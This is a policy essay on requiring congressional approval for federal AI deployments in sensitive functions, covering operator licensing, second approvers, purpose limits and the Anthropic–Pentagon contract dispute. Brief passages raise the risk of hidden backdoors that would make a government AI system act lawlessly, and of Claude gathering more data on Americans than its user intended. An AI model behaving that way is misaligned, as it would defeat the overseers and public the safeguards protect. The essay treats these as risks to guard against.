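# Non-technical safeguards for approved AI deployments: operator rules, purpose limits and automated reporting

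## What an approval by Congress would be, and what can be attached to it

A non-technical safeguard for an AI system is a condition on the people and agencies that use it, such as a rule about who may operate it or a duty to report what they did with it. It leaves the software unchanged. In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (May 2026), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed that US federal agencies should need the consent of Congress before they use advanced AI in the functions most open to abuse, and that Congress could attach such conditions to each consent. Congress has enacted no such requirement, so there is no evidence yet of how the conditions would work on an approved AI system. The available evidence comes from comparable regimes, such as the federal rules on searching intercepted communications and city laws on police surveillance technology.

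### How an approval would come about

Congress would begin by listing certain government functions as *protected use cases*. O'Keefe suggests criminal investigations, domestic intelligence gathering and analysis, domestic military deployments, and prosecutions. Misuse in any of these could damage the constitutional order, and remedies after the fact do little to repair that damage. If the list is too narrow, officials can commit the worst abuses just outside it, but a list that is too broad slows ordinary administration for little gain in liberty. O'Keefe expects that the work of many agencies could stay off the list entirely.

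Congress would then forbid AI, or specified types of AI, in every protected use case unless a statute expressly allowed it. The Posse Comitatus Act similarly bars the regular military from enforcing the law at home unless Congress or the Constitution expressly authorises it. Federal employees who wilfully broke the AI ban, and vendors who wilfully helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

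This default changes who has to win a vote. Today, if a president wants to deploy an AI system and Congress objects, Congress generally has to pass a statute to stop it. The president can veto that statute, so the objectors may need two-thirds of each chamber. Under a default ban, the president needs a statute to deploy the system, and a bare majority in either chamber can withhold it, so gridlock would block deployment instead of favouring it. The ban would be hard to enact because it is itself a statute, and either the president would have to sign away some power or Congress would have to override a veto. O'Keefe's article leaves this difficulty aside.

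O'Keefe would have Congress exempt at least two things in advance. One is "narrow" AI, which roughly means systems that do a single limited kind of task. He grants that such systems carry serious risks but thinks them unlikely to displace civil servants on a destabilising scale, which is the danger that concerns him. This exemption could cover a lot. Agents of the Department of Homeland Security use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and confirm their identities by biometric matching. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes it as one of the department's most controversial uses of AI, but it would probably count as narrow because it does only one thing. An agency might also chain several narrow tools together (one to match records, one to rank suspects, one to draft warrant applications) into something much like the general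 system that the ban targets, and the exemption could cover that too unless the statute judged the combination as a whole.

The other exemption covers testing and development. The scheme would not work without it, because an agency cannot describe a system precisely to Congress until it has built and tried one. O'Keefe calls the definition of testing "a manageable legislative drafting task". That may be so, but the executive branch's current rules suggest that the wording matters a great deal. The White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, exempted pilot programmes from the minimum safeguards for risky AI. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the agency's own chief AI officer must certify it. People must be able to opt in or out "when possible", and the agency must still apply the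 safeguards "where practicable". A pilot that meets these conditions can still affect real people. For criminal investigation, a narrower exemption would let agencies test on closed cases or invented records, but require an approval before any output reached an investigator working on an open case.

O'Keefe wants Congress to fund prototypes generously, partly so that vendors take part despite the chance of rejection. Agencies would brief the relevant committees along the way and ask which tests to run. When a system was ready, the president would send Congress a proposal describing the system, including its AI models and their technical safeguards, and giving the test results. The proposal would also list the authorised users, the permitted and prohibited uses, the means of oversight and the modifications the agency might make later.

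Then the two branches would negotiate, Congress would amend the bill, and both chambers would vote on it as ordinary legislation. If the president signed it or Congress overrode a veto, that one deployment would be legal and the ban would stay in force for every other system. *Approval* here means a law of this kind, which permits one described deployment that would otherwise be illegal.

Software keeps changing after Congress approves it, so Congress has to specify which changes need a new vote. O'Keefe would expressly allow work that maintains core functions, improves the user interface or strengthens cybersecurity, and prohibit adapting the software to new and riskier uses. Congress could also approve a small deployment first and expand it as confidence grew.

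Because the scheme rests entirely on statute, no Congress can bind the next. A later majority could pass a two-line approval with no conditions. Supporters would have to win the conditions again in each bill, and O'Keefe can say only that fairly specific proposals would serve the purpose best.

Although the subject here is the government's own use of AI, Congress could attach similar conditions to approvals of commercial models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, would have a new federal agency set up a review process for those models.

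### Why Congress, and why one system at a time

The need for other people to carry out orders is much of what restrains a president. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) explains why those people sometimes refuse. The law protects civil servants from punishment at work for refusing to break it, and a later administration may prosecute those who break it. They also have their own political and moral commitments. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees or officers spoke up. An AI system has none of these motives unless someone builds them in, and O'Keefe and colleagues expect the government to build its systems to keep secrets. The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* similarly suggests that, "at first blush", national security AI weakens leaks and tensions between agencies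 as checks.

Scale makes this worse. One wicked official can do limited harm, but O'Keefe thinks one AI system could eventually do the work of entire bureaucracies and act faster than a court can issue an injunction. If so, the system's design matters at least as much as the choice of department head. Department heads already need Senate confirmation under the Constitution, and O'Keefe's "advice and consent" applies the same idea to the software.

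This argument depends on government AI being perfectly obedient, which it need not be. *Law-Following AI*, an earlier article whose proposal O'Keefe describes as partly his own, called for a legal requirement that AI agents in government refuse illegal orders, and for a rule that anyone who wants to deploy such an agent must first show that it follows the law. The article contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when that suits their principal, as a drug smuggler might keep to the speed limit. (Vendors can also write limits into their contracts, though the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic were in a dispute over such limits in early 2026.) O'Keefe still wants bright-line rules of this kind but no longer thinks they are enough, because the law has gaps, clever systems will be good at finding them, and conduct inside a gap is lawful by definition.

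Human resistance isn't always good, since presidents with lawful and popular programmes face it too. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check. Their narrower worry is that AI might remove the friction everywhere at once, including where liberty depends on it.

These are reasons for Congress to have some control. O'Keefe argues that Congress should review each system individually instead of relying on general rules, because a government AI system embodies a great many design choices that legislators cannot anticipate, let alone settle in advance.

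Two bills from 2026 show what rules written in advance can do. *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), a summary from Senator Slotkin's office, describes a bill that would prohibit three uses of AI by the Defense Department, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. A flat ban works for uses that should never be allowed. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), from the Arms Control Association, describes the Senate Armed Services Committee's June draft of the annual defence bill, which mostly sets general standards. Personnel would have to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, and the weapons would have to allow human intervention and keep records of how they select targets. The phrase about human judgement was already in a Pentagon directive, where it has lacked a clear definition. A standard that covers every system has to be loose,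 so someone must decide whether each system meets it. Under the draft, the Pentagon's own reviewers and testers would still largely make that decision.

In an approval, Congress would decide a smaller question, whether a particular system, with its test results and conditions, is acceptable for a particular job. O'Keefe compares this to a confirmation hearing, in which senators weigh a nominee's record and character without a statute that defines good character. The comparison is a little generous, because an agency could replace an AI system with a new version the week after the vote, which it cannot do with a nominee. O'Keefe also gives no evidence that members of Congress would judge AI systems well, and he counts their lack of capacity as perhaps the most compelling objection to his plan. But he seems right that it is easier to examine the claim that a particular system ignores party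 membership than to write, in advance, a rule against every way a future system might infer it.

### The crime-search system

O'Keefe imagines a system, here called the crime-search system, that combines information several agencies already hold lawfully: purchased data, material from the open internet, intelligence sources, footage from public security cameras, and facts that people have reported to the government themselves, for instance in mortgage applications. The system searches all of it for possible crimes. When it finds one, it obtains warrants for more information and then decides whether to recommend prosecution.

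It would probably uncover thousands of unnoticed crimes, and O'Keefe allows that this might be valuable. Some of the danger comes just from combining data. In *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that AI tools can easily combine information to reveal sensitive facts about a person, with no prior probable cause. People used to have some protection because surveillance took so much work.

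O'Keefe's main fear is selective use, in which a government scrutinises its opponents systematically and leaves its friends alone. This takes little dishonesty. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of mortgage applications contain a false statement serious enough to prosecute, and that prosecutors can handle 500 such cases a year. A search of a million applications would yield 20,000 suspects, so somebody would have to choose whom to prosecute. If an official instead confined the search to 50,000 applicants who gave money to the opposition party, it would yield 1,000 suspects, twice as many as prosecutors could handle, all of whom had made a false statement.

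A judge who receives one of the resulting warrant applications will correctly find it sound. The abuse lies in the pattern across cases, and the judge sees only one. A defendant can argue selective or vindictive prosecution, but O'Keefe notes that this defence is hard to win.

### Technical and non-technical safeguards

A technical safeguard is built into the AI system or its software. For instance, the crime-search system might reject any search that uses party donations as a filter. A non-technical safeguard constrains people and agencies. For example, a statute might allow only trained career investigators to give the system tasks. O'Keefe divides the safeguards Congress could require into technical, legal, informational and organisational ones. He does not define these categories, but they can naturally be read as grouping safeguards by what they act on.

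| Safeguard | What it acts on | Example for the crime-search system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The software | The system rejects a search that filters people by party donations |
| Legal | What people may lawfully do | The approval confines searches to a list of serious crimes and penalises any other use |
| Informational | What people outside the agency know | The agency sends Congress a quarterly count of searches by type of crime and by district |
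| Organisational | How the agency divides the work | An official outside the search unit reviews each recommendation to prosecute |

Technical and informational safeguards overlap, and most real protections need elements of both. For example, an audit log depends on software to record who used the system, when, for what stated purpose and with what result. It becomes an informational safeguard once someone outside the agency has a right to read it.

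Even a crime-search system that is accurate, secure and unwilling to break the law would have done what its operator wanted in the mortgage example. Each step was lawful and each suspect was guilty, so an agent designed to refuse illegal orders may find nothing to refuse. A block on selecting people by party donations would have caught that search, but an official could have selected them by neighbourhood, profession or magazine subscription instead. A purpose limit, a rule about what the system may be used for, can forbid the aim whichever criterion the official uses. A report that breaks down searches by district gives an outsider some chance of noticing if someone pursues that aim again.

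Software settings also cannot control what people do with a system's output once it has left the system. If an analyst emails a list of names, a legal duty can still bind the recipient. The agency that runs the software can also usually alter it. Vought's memorandum lists inappropriate repurposing, the use of AI in a context for which it was not intended, among the sources of risk, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask how Congress could be confident that a system has no hidden "backdoors" that would make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions. Congress cannot rely on a technical safeguard unless someone independent can check that it is still switched on, and the right to check is a non-technical matter.

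Non-technical safeguards also depend on technical ones. Written rules restrain only people who fear the consequences of breaking them, and a malicious government, the case O'Keefe worries about most, may not fear them much. He says that without technical safeguards the system would be easy to turn on political opponents. An approval of the crime-search system would therefore specify the software as well as who may operate the system, for what purposes, what the agency must report, whether another AI system may write the reports, and what happens if someone breaks a condition.

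### The rules in force now

For now, the executive branch largely sets its own rules. President Trump set AI policy for the national security agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), without a vote in Congress. The main document for most other federal uses is Vought's memorandum of April 2025.

Under Vought's memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Many police uses are presumed to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, forecasting crime and monitoring social media, so the crime-search system would qualify. The agency would have to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment and have an uninvolved colleague review it, monitor the results, train the operators, ensure human oversight and, where appropriate, let affected people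 appeal. These requirements are fairly thorough and mostly non-technical, and if the agency could not meet them it would have to stop using the system.

The weakness is that the agency's own chief AI officer may waive any of the practices for a particular system, on a written finding that compliance would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary where law and policy allow. Nobody outside the executive branch has to agree to the waiver. The intelligence agencies need not follow the practices, and the memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, although the crime-search system would draw on intelligence sources. The memorandum gives the public no rights. A later budget director could withdraw it, as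 Vought withdrew its predecessor, though he kept many of the same practices.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI uses into compliance or switch them off, and FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their progress. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses. Waivers were rare, and the Department of Energy was one of the few agencies with one in use. Some agencies instead reclassified systems as not high-impact, which freed them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for an AI records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two Copilot office assistants at a national laboratory. Those decisions may well have been correct, since an office assistant is very different from a system that picks suspects, but each time the agency that stood to benefit made the decision. The Departments of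 Justice and Homeland Security, which would most likely run a crime-search system, had not posted updated inventories of their AI uses. Homeland Security had by then been in a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days.

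## Rules on who may operate the system

Vought's memorandum requires agencies to train the people who use high-impact AI, but each agency chooses those people. Congress could set rules for that choice itself when it approves a system. O'Keefe suggests this but does not say what the rules should contain. The rules matter because they determine who works with the system, and once AI has replaced most of the officials who might refuse a vindictive order, only those few people can still refuse.

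### The people the rule has to cover

The crime-search system would involve at least four jobs. An investigator gives it a task, such as searching one state's mortgage applications for false statements about income. A supervisor or lawyer approves the task. Other investigators and prosecutors act on the results by applying for warrants or opening cases. Engineers maintain the software and its input data.

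A rule about who may log in would cover only some of these people. A prosecutor who never touches the system can still pick some names off its list and ignore the rest, so people who act on its output need to count as operators too. A May 2026 draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* addresses a similar problem with weapons. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy on both autonomous weapons and AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. Engineers are easier to overlook, but they also need to count as operators, because an engineer who adjusts how the system ranks suspects can change the result of every search without ordering one.

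The rules have to specify what qualifies a person for each job. The usual tests are office, training and clearance. Office probably matters most, because a career civil servant has some legal protection when refusing to break the law, and a political appointee whom the president can dismiss at will has much less. Training has to cover the particular system, including its known errors, and trainees need somewhere to practise on cases that affect nobody. Congress has already ordered the Pentagon to set up a task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments for this kind of practice. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, praise Congress for giving staff training as much attention there as testing. A security clearance shows that the government trusts someone with secrets, not that the person would resist a bad order. The executive branch also grants and withdraws clearances,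 so an agency could remove an awkward operator by withdrawing theirs.

Each use of the system needs to be recorded under a named person, with a personal login, a case number and an audit log entry that nobody involved can edit. The entry should also include the name of whoever requested the search. Otherwise a senior official can tell an authorised analyst to run a search, and the log will show only the analyst.

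### Licences and training

Nuclear power has the strictest operator rules now in use. Under Part 55 of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, nobody may work the controls of a US power reactor without a personal licence from the Commission, except a trainee supervised by a licensed operator. Candidates sit a written examination and an operating test, and must be medically fit. A separate senior licence lets the holder direct other operators. Each licence covers a particular facility and expires after six years, or earlier if the holder leaves the job. Holders must also keep requalifying, which includes an operating test every year.

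Much of this would carry over to the crime-search system. An outside body decides who is competent, so the employer cannot approve someone merely because it is convenient. The licence belongs to an individual, who has a personal stake in keeping it. It covers only one plant, and a certificate could likewise cover only one AI system and lapse when a major update changes how the system behaves.

But a reactor licence is evidence of skill, and a skilled operator could run the search of opposition donors without error. Reactor operators and their employers also mostly want the same thing, a safe reactor. In a politically motivated investigation, the employer may be the problem, and no operator examination will detect that. Licensing therefore protects well against careless use but only partly against abuse, mainly by stopping an agency from bringing in unqualified loyalists overnight.

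The European Union's AI Act requires less. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk AI system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation itself judges whether they meet these requirements. Authority matters because a trained reviewer who cannot stop a case can only observe it. This duty was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing.

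American experience with face recognition shows that an agency left to judge its own staff may not require them to be trained. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security that used outside face-recognition services. It reported in September 2023 that all seven had at first let staff use the services without requiring face-recognition training. The agencies with available data ran about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them with no training requirement in force. At the FBI, 196 people had used one such service and only 10 had completed the training. FBI officials had told colleagues that certain staff had to take it, but in practice the bureau only recommended it.

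By April 2023, two of the seven agencies required training. Both departments issued policies on face recognition later that year, after GAO had recommended changes. GAO's count of training records shows that officials can describe a training rule that hardly exists in practice. It does not show how many of the 60,000 searches were wrong, or whether trained staff would have done better. The obvious remedy is to add a technical check that refuses a login to anyone without a current training certificate. On its first day, this check would have blocked 186 people at the FBI.

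### Two people instead of one

The US military requires at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. Each must know enough about the task to notice if the other does something wrong or unauthorised.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act applies a similar idea to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, such as from their faces in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. However, EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to someone's detention, but agencies working in them also have the most matches to check and the strongest case that a second check is slow.

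The value of a second reviewer depends on how independently the two reviewers judge. If each, working alone, misses one improper search in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same search only one time in a hundred. But if the second reviewer can see that the first has approved a search, and goes along with that nine times in ten, the pair will miss about nine improper searches in a hundred, hardly better than one reviewer. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has written down a reason would help.

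Two analysts who report to the same director may still both approve a search because the director wants it, however carefully they read it. For the crime-search system, the second approver should come from an office with a different chain of command, preferably one whose head doesn't benefit from more prosecutions. The FBI already requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve some searches of intercepted communications, but those approvers work for the FBI.

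### Keeping politicians out of individual cases

Since 1998, section 7217 of the federal tax code has made it a crime for certain senior officials to ask the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. It covers the president, the vice-president, the staff of their offices, and most cabinet-level officials. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury's inspector general for tax matters. Making the request or wilfully failing to report it can bring up to five years in prison.

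The duty to report is clever because it helps a junior employee resist an improper call. Without the duty, the employee would have to either obey quietly or find the courage to object. The duty makes staying silent a crime, and the employee can tell the caller so.

One gap in Section 7217 would matter a great deal for the crime-search system. The law protects "any particular taxpayer", so it may not cover an official who asks for more audits of a whole category of people. That gap is tolerable for a tax agency with limited staff, since general priorities are a legitimate subject for elected officials. But a system that can search a million files in an afternoon turns a category into a list of names almost at once. A workable version of the rule would have to cover groups defined by politics or defined so narrowly that they amount to a list of people.

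The law also leaves out the attorney general, who supervises federal prosecutions and needs to give directions about them. The same exemption in a crime-search approval would excuse the official with the most power over the system. It would be better to let the attorney general give directions about cases but require each one in writing, in the audit log, where an outside reader can find it. (A president might object that the Constitution does not let Congress decide who carries out executive work. That objection is stronger against a ban on directions than against a duty to record them.)

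### Naming a responsible commander

The House committee's May 2026 draft called for operator intervention in military AI, ways to override a system, and training in proportion to the risk. It did not require the Pentagon to identify anyone, but Basumallik and colleagues report that the amended version called for procedures to identify the people responsible for "authorizing, supervising, and terminating such use of force".

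Specifying who may authorise, watch and call off an operation is better than requiring "a human in the loop". Otherwise, one officer may authorise an attack while another watches it, and it may be unclear which of them can call it off. The crime-search system has the same problem. If a search turns out to rest on bad data after investigators have obtained forty warrants, someone must be responsible for stopping the other cases.

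A separate House bill, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would put a similar duty into permanent law, whereas the committee's wording would have the Pentagon write the requirement into its own policy within a year. Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the separate bill in July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), it would subject intentionally lethal uses to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". The "or" matters because oversight can mean that somebody watches a screen while the system proceeds, without the system having to wait for anyone's approval.

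The Senate committee's version required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) uses the same phrase and defines it. The commander or operator must be able to understand the context in which the weapon is working, through training and the weapon's design, and must be able to supervise, intervene or end the use of force. This definition covers what people can do as well as their job title, so it would exclude an operator who is able to stop the weapon but does not know when to do so.

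Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), goes furthest on individual accountability. It would require a "designated commander" for each engagement or class of engagements, who would be accountable no matter how much AI contributed to choosing the target. The system would have to keep records of its operators' actions that are detailed enough for a later review. Its interface would have to distinguish clearly between the operator's actions and the weapon's, and trained operators would need clear procedures to activate, terminate and disable every function.

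The bill defines the designated commander as the "highest ranking commissioned officer" in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, that could be a general who is responsible for thousands of engagements and knows about very few of them. The phrase "class of engagements" would allow one designation to cover many engagements. Senior people with too much to do tend to delegate, and Basumallik and colleagues fear this may happen on a Pentagon committee meant to prepare for advanced AI. An approval should name the person who actually decides, and the agency head should also be answerable for appointing that person.

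The weapons bills aim to keep commanders in control, and Schiff's would have the chain of command for AI weapons mirror the ordinary one. This is sensible if the danger is a machine that kills someone its commander did not mean to kill. With the crime-search system, the commander may be the one who misuses it. Clear lines of command would then help an investigator find the culprit afterwards, but they would also help the culprit get the search done. The rule therefore also needs to give someone outside the chain of command the power to refuse a search.

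The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The House and Senate wording described here comes from earlier versions, and the negotiators were free to change or drop it.

### Cases that strain the rule

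**Contractors.** Private firms may build the crime-search system, host it and supply some of the analysts. Their staff do not have a civil servant's job protection, and their employer wants the contract renewed. An agency may also lose track of what happens on a vendor's system. GAO reported in 2021 that 13 federal agencies were not tracking which outside face-recognition systems their employees used. One agency told the auditors that its staff used none, then polled the staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches. The simplest rule is to let contractors maintain the software under supervision but bar them from giving it tasks or deciding what to do with the results. The agency should also hold the audit log itself.

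If six analysts share one login, the log shows which account was used but not who used it. Sharing usually starts innocently, when a new colleague is waiting for access or a night shift wants to avoid logging in again. The approval could treat any use of another person's login as unauthorised use by both people. It should also require the agency to issue new accounts quickly, because if the rule stops people from doing their jobs for three weeks, exceptions will be made.

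Operators may come to approve everything the system proposes. A reviewer who has seen it be right 200 times in a row will reasonably expect it to be right again, and a heavy workload makes this worse. Suppose ten reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, handle the 20,000 suspects from the mortgage example. They have 48 minutes for each suspect if the system finds 20,000 a year, but only four minutes if it finds 20,000 a month. At four minutes each, approval becomes a formality even if every reviewer is honest.

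Schiff's bill allows testing to examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgement and can reject a suggestion, but doesn't require it. An approval should require this test, and should repeat it after deployment. One way to run it is to slip recommendations with known faults into the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many they catch. The House bill that Axios describes would instead require commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a source that is not AI. An investigator could do the equivalent by reading the original mortgage file and tax record instead of the system's summary of them. The House bill exempts missile defence, presumably because an incoming missile leaves no time to check, but an investigator has time to check a mortgage form for a false statement.

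Reviewers must also still be able to do the work themselves. A prosecutor who has not built a fraud case without the system in five years may struggle to notice when the system builds a bad one. The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of essential military skills.

When each search took an analyst a day, limiting the number of analysts to 50 also limited the number of searches. Once one person can direct thousands of AI agents, limiting the number of analysts no longer limits searches, so the approval must also set a maximum number of searches or recommendations.

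It also has to say what counts as a human decision. Under Schiff's bill, if a weapon engages only targets a human operator has already selected, the operator may select a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. By analogy, an operator could authorise a search of the loan files from one suspect bank branch, but an instruction to look for fraud anywhere would leave the selection to the agents. The bill also bars unmanned weapons that lose contact with their operators from picking new targets by themselves. Agents in the crime-search system could likewise stop when the operator who started them logs out or loses authorisation.

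Headcount can also mislead Congress. A 2025 defence law requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but it counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. A strict operator rule would make this more likely. For example, a crime-search system could fall below a similar threshold because the rule limited it to 40 carefully chosen operators.

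An immigration agency's AI system might send the crime-search system a request that no person typed, and the log would show a request from one machine to another. If the rule says only that "operators" need authorisation, a lawyer could argue that it did not apply because no operator was involved.

A total ban on automated requests would be clear but would block harmless ones, such as a nightly check that two databases agree. The approval could instead allow automated requests for a short list of maintenance tasks and require a named operator for any search for people. That operator must have authorised the particular search. If a standing instruction is enough, someone can sign one in January and by June be the "responsible human" for 90,000 searches they knew nothing about.

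### A clause for the crime-search system

An operator clause for the crime-search system might read as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. *Certificates.* Only a person with a current certificate may give the system a task, approve a task, use its output in a criminal case, or change its software or data. A board outside the agency shall examine candidates on closed cases and issue certificates for one job only. A certificate lapses after two years, or when the board finds that an update has materially changed the system.
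2. *Eligibility.* Only career federal employees may give or approve tasks or use the output. Contractors may hold maintenance certificates and shall work under a career employee's supervision. No political appointee may hold a certificate.
3. *Second approval.* Before any search for people begins, an approver from an office outside the investigating agency shall review it and record a reason, without seeing any other reviewer's decision. If a life is in immediate danger, the search may begin at once, and the approver shall review it within 24 hours.
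4. *Named authorisation.* One certified person shall authorise each search individually, including any search that another AI system requests. Nobody may use another person's login. The system shall stop a search when the authorising person's certificate ends.
5. *Checking the output.* Before anyone seeks a warrant or recommends a prosecution, a certified investigator shall read the original records and sign a statement that they support the step. No investigator may sign more than 20 such statements a week.
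6. *Outside direction.* No one in the White House, and no political appointee other than the attorney general, may ask anyone to start, stop or alter a search of a particular person, or of a group defined by political activity or narrowly enough to identify its members. The attorney general may do so only in writing, and the agency shall enter the direction in the audit log. Anyone who receives a forbidden request shall report it to the inspector general within seven days.

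The weekly limit in item 5 is deliberately low. With 25 investigators, it allows 500 statements a week, or 26,000 a year. That is still far more than the 500 mortgage cases that prosecutors in the example could handle. Congress could lower the limit or tie it to the number of prosecutors, so that the system does not build up a large stock of provable crimes that someone could later choose from.

Item 3 would probably cause the most resistance, because it gives another office a veto over investigators' work. A slow or hostile approver could obstruct legitimate cases, so Congress might need to add a deadline and an appeal process. A less obvious weakness, in Item 1, is that the agency would still decide which employees to put forward for examination, and its leaders could fill the pool with sympathetic people over a few years. The board could reduce this risk by accepting applications directly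 from any eligible employee and assigning certified operators to cases at random.

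## Limits on what the system may be used for

A purpose limit binds operators even if an agency fills the operator pool with loyalists. But Congress has to describe misuse well enough that an official evading the limit cannot easily claim to be obeying it. How well the limit works depends largely on the form Congress chooses for it.

### Permitted uses, forbidden uses and general standards

Congress could list the permitted uses and forbid the rest, for example by approving the crime-search system only to look for mortgage fraud, bribery and human trafficking. It could instead list forbidden uses, such as identifying protesters or journalists' sources, and allow the rest. Or it could set a general standard, for instance that every search must be "necessary for, and proportionate to, a serious public need". The FBI works under a general standard when it searches intercepted communications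 for foreign intelligence.

The form matters most for uses that nobody foresaw when Congress voted. For example, after a hurricane, emergency officials might want to use the system's camera footage and purchased data to find missing residents. Or a White House personnel office might want to check everyone who applies for a government job for undetected crimes.

| Form of limit | Finding hurricane victims | Vetting job applicants |
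|---|---|---|
| List of permitted uses | Forbidden until Congress adds it | Forbidden until Congress adds it |
| List of forbidden uses | Allowed | Allowed |
| General standard | Probably allowed | An agency lawyer could argue either way |

A list of permitted uses would delay the hurricane search, but the officials who want it have good reason to ask Congress for it in public. With a list of forbidden uses, officials could start the vetting without asking Congress. A general standard could give the right answer in both cases, but the agency's own lawyer would apply it first, and applicants who never learned of the search could not challenge it.

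The closed list of permitted uses also fits the default ban. A list of forbidden uses would reverse that default for the approved system by allowing any use not listed.

Besides a closed list of permitted uses, Congress needs a short list of forbidden aims that applies within those uses. The permitted uses would include investigating mortgage fraud, so that list alone would allow a search of opposition donors for mortgage fraud.

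The entries on the list also have to be narrow. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code covers knowingly false statements on almost any matter the federal government handles, so including it would make the list almost open-ended. Section 1014, on false statements to lenders, is much narrower.

### Why "any lawful use" adds no limit

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. The provision allows every use that the law doesn't already forbid, so the Pentagon may do exactly what it could do under a contract with no purpose limit. At most, the vendor gains a claim for breach of contract if the Pentagon breaks the law.

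Limiting the system to lawful uses still permits a lot where the law is old. For example, no general rule stops the crime-search system from reading all of the agencies' records together. In practice, the customer's lawyers are also the first to decide what "lawful" means.

An "any lawful use" provision in a contract has one merit, which is that it excludes a use as soon as Congress outlaws it. In an approval, however, the phrase would defeat the purpose, because the default ban is the law that makes the system unlawful. Approving the system for "any lawful use" would lift that ban and leave only the older rules that Congress had already judged too weak.

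### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon's demand for this phrase led to a long fight with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Judge Rita Lin, a federal trial judge in northern California, set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

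That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them and kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI made things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

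Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it still refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger and the second treats it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

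Hegseth then made formal designations under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts. One statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Judge Lin blocked that designation with a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, had denied it a hearing beforehand, and had shown no risk of the kind the statute covers. The Pentagon could choose another vendor, but it could not impose these penalties.

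Anthropic lost its challenge under the other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate the government's information technology. A panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused in April to suspend the exclusion and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had ample reason to doubt whether Claude would perform as needed. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating through years of Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not authorise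 the exclusion.

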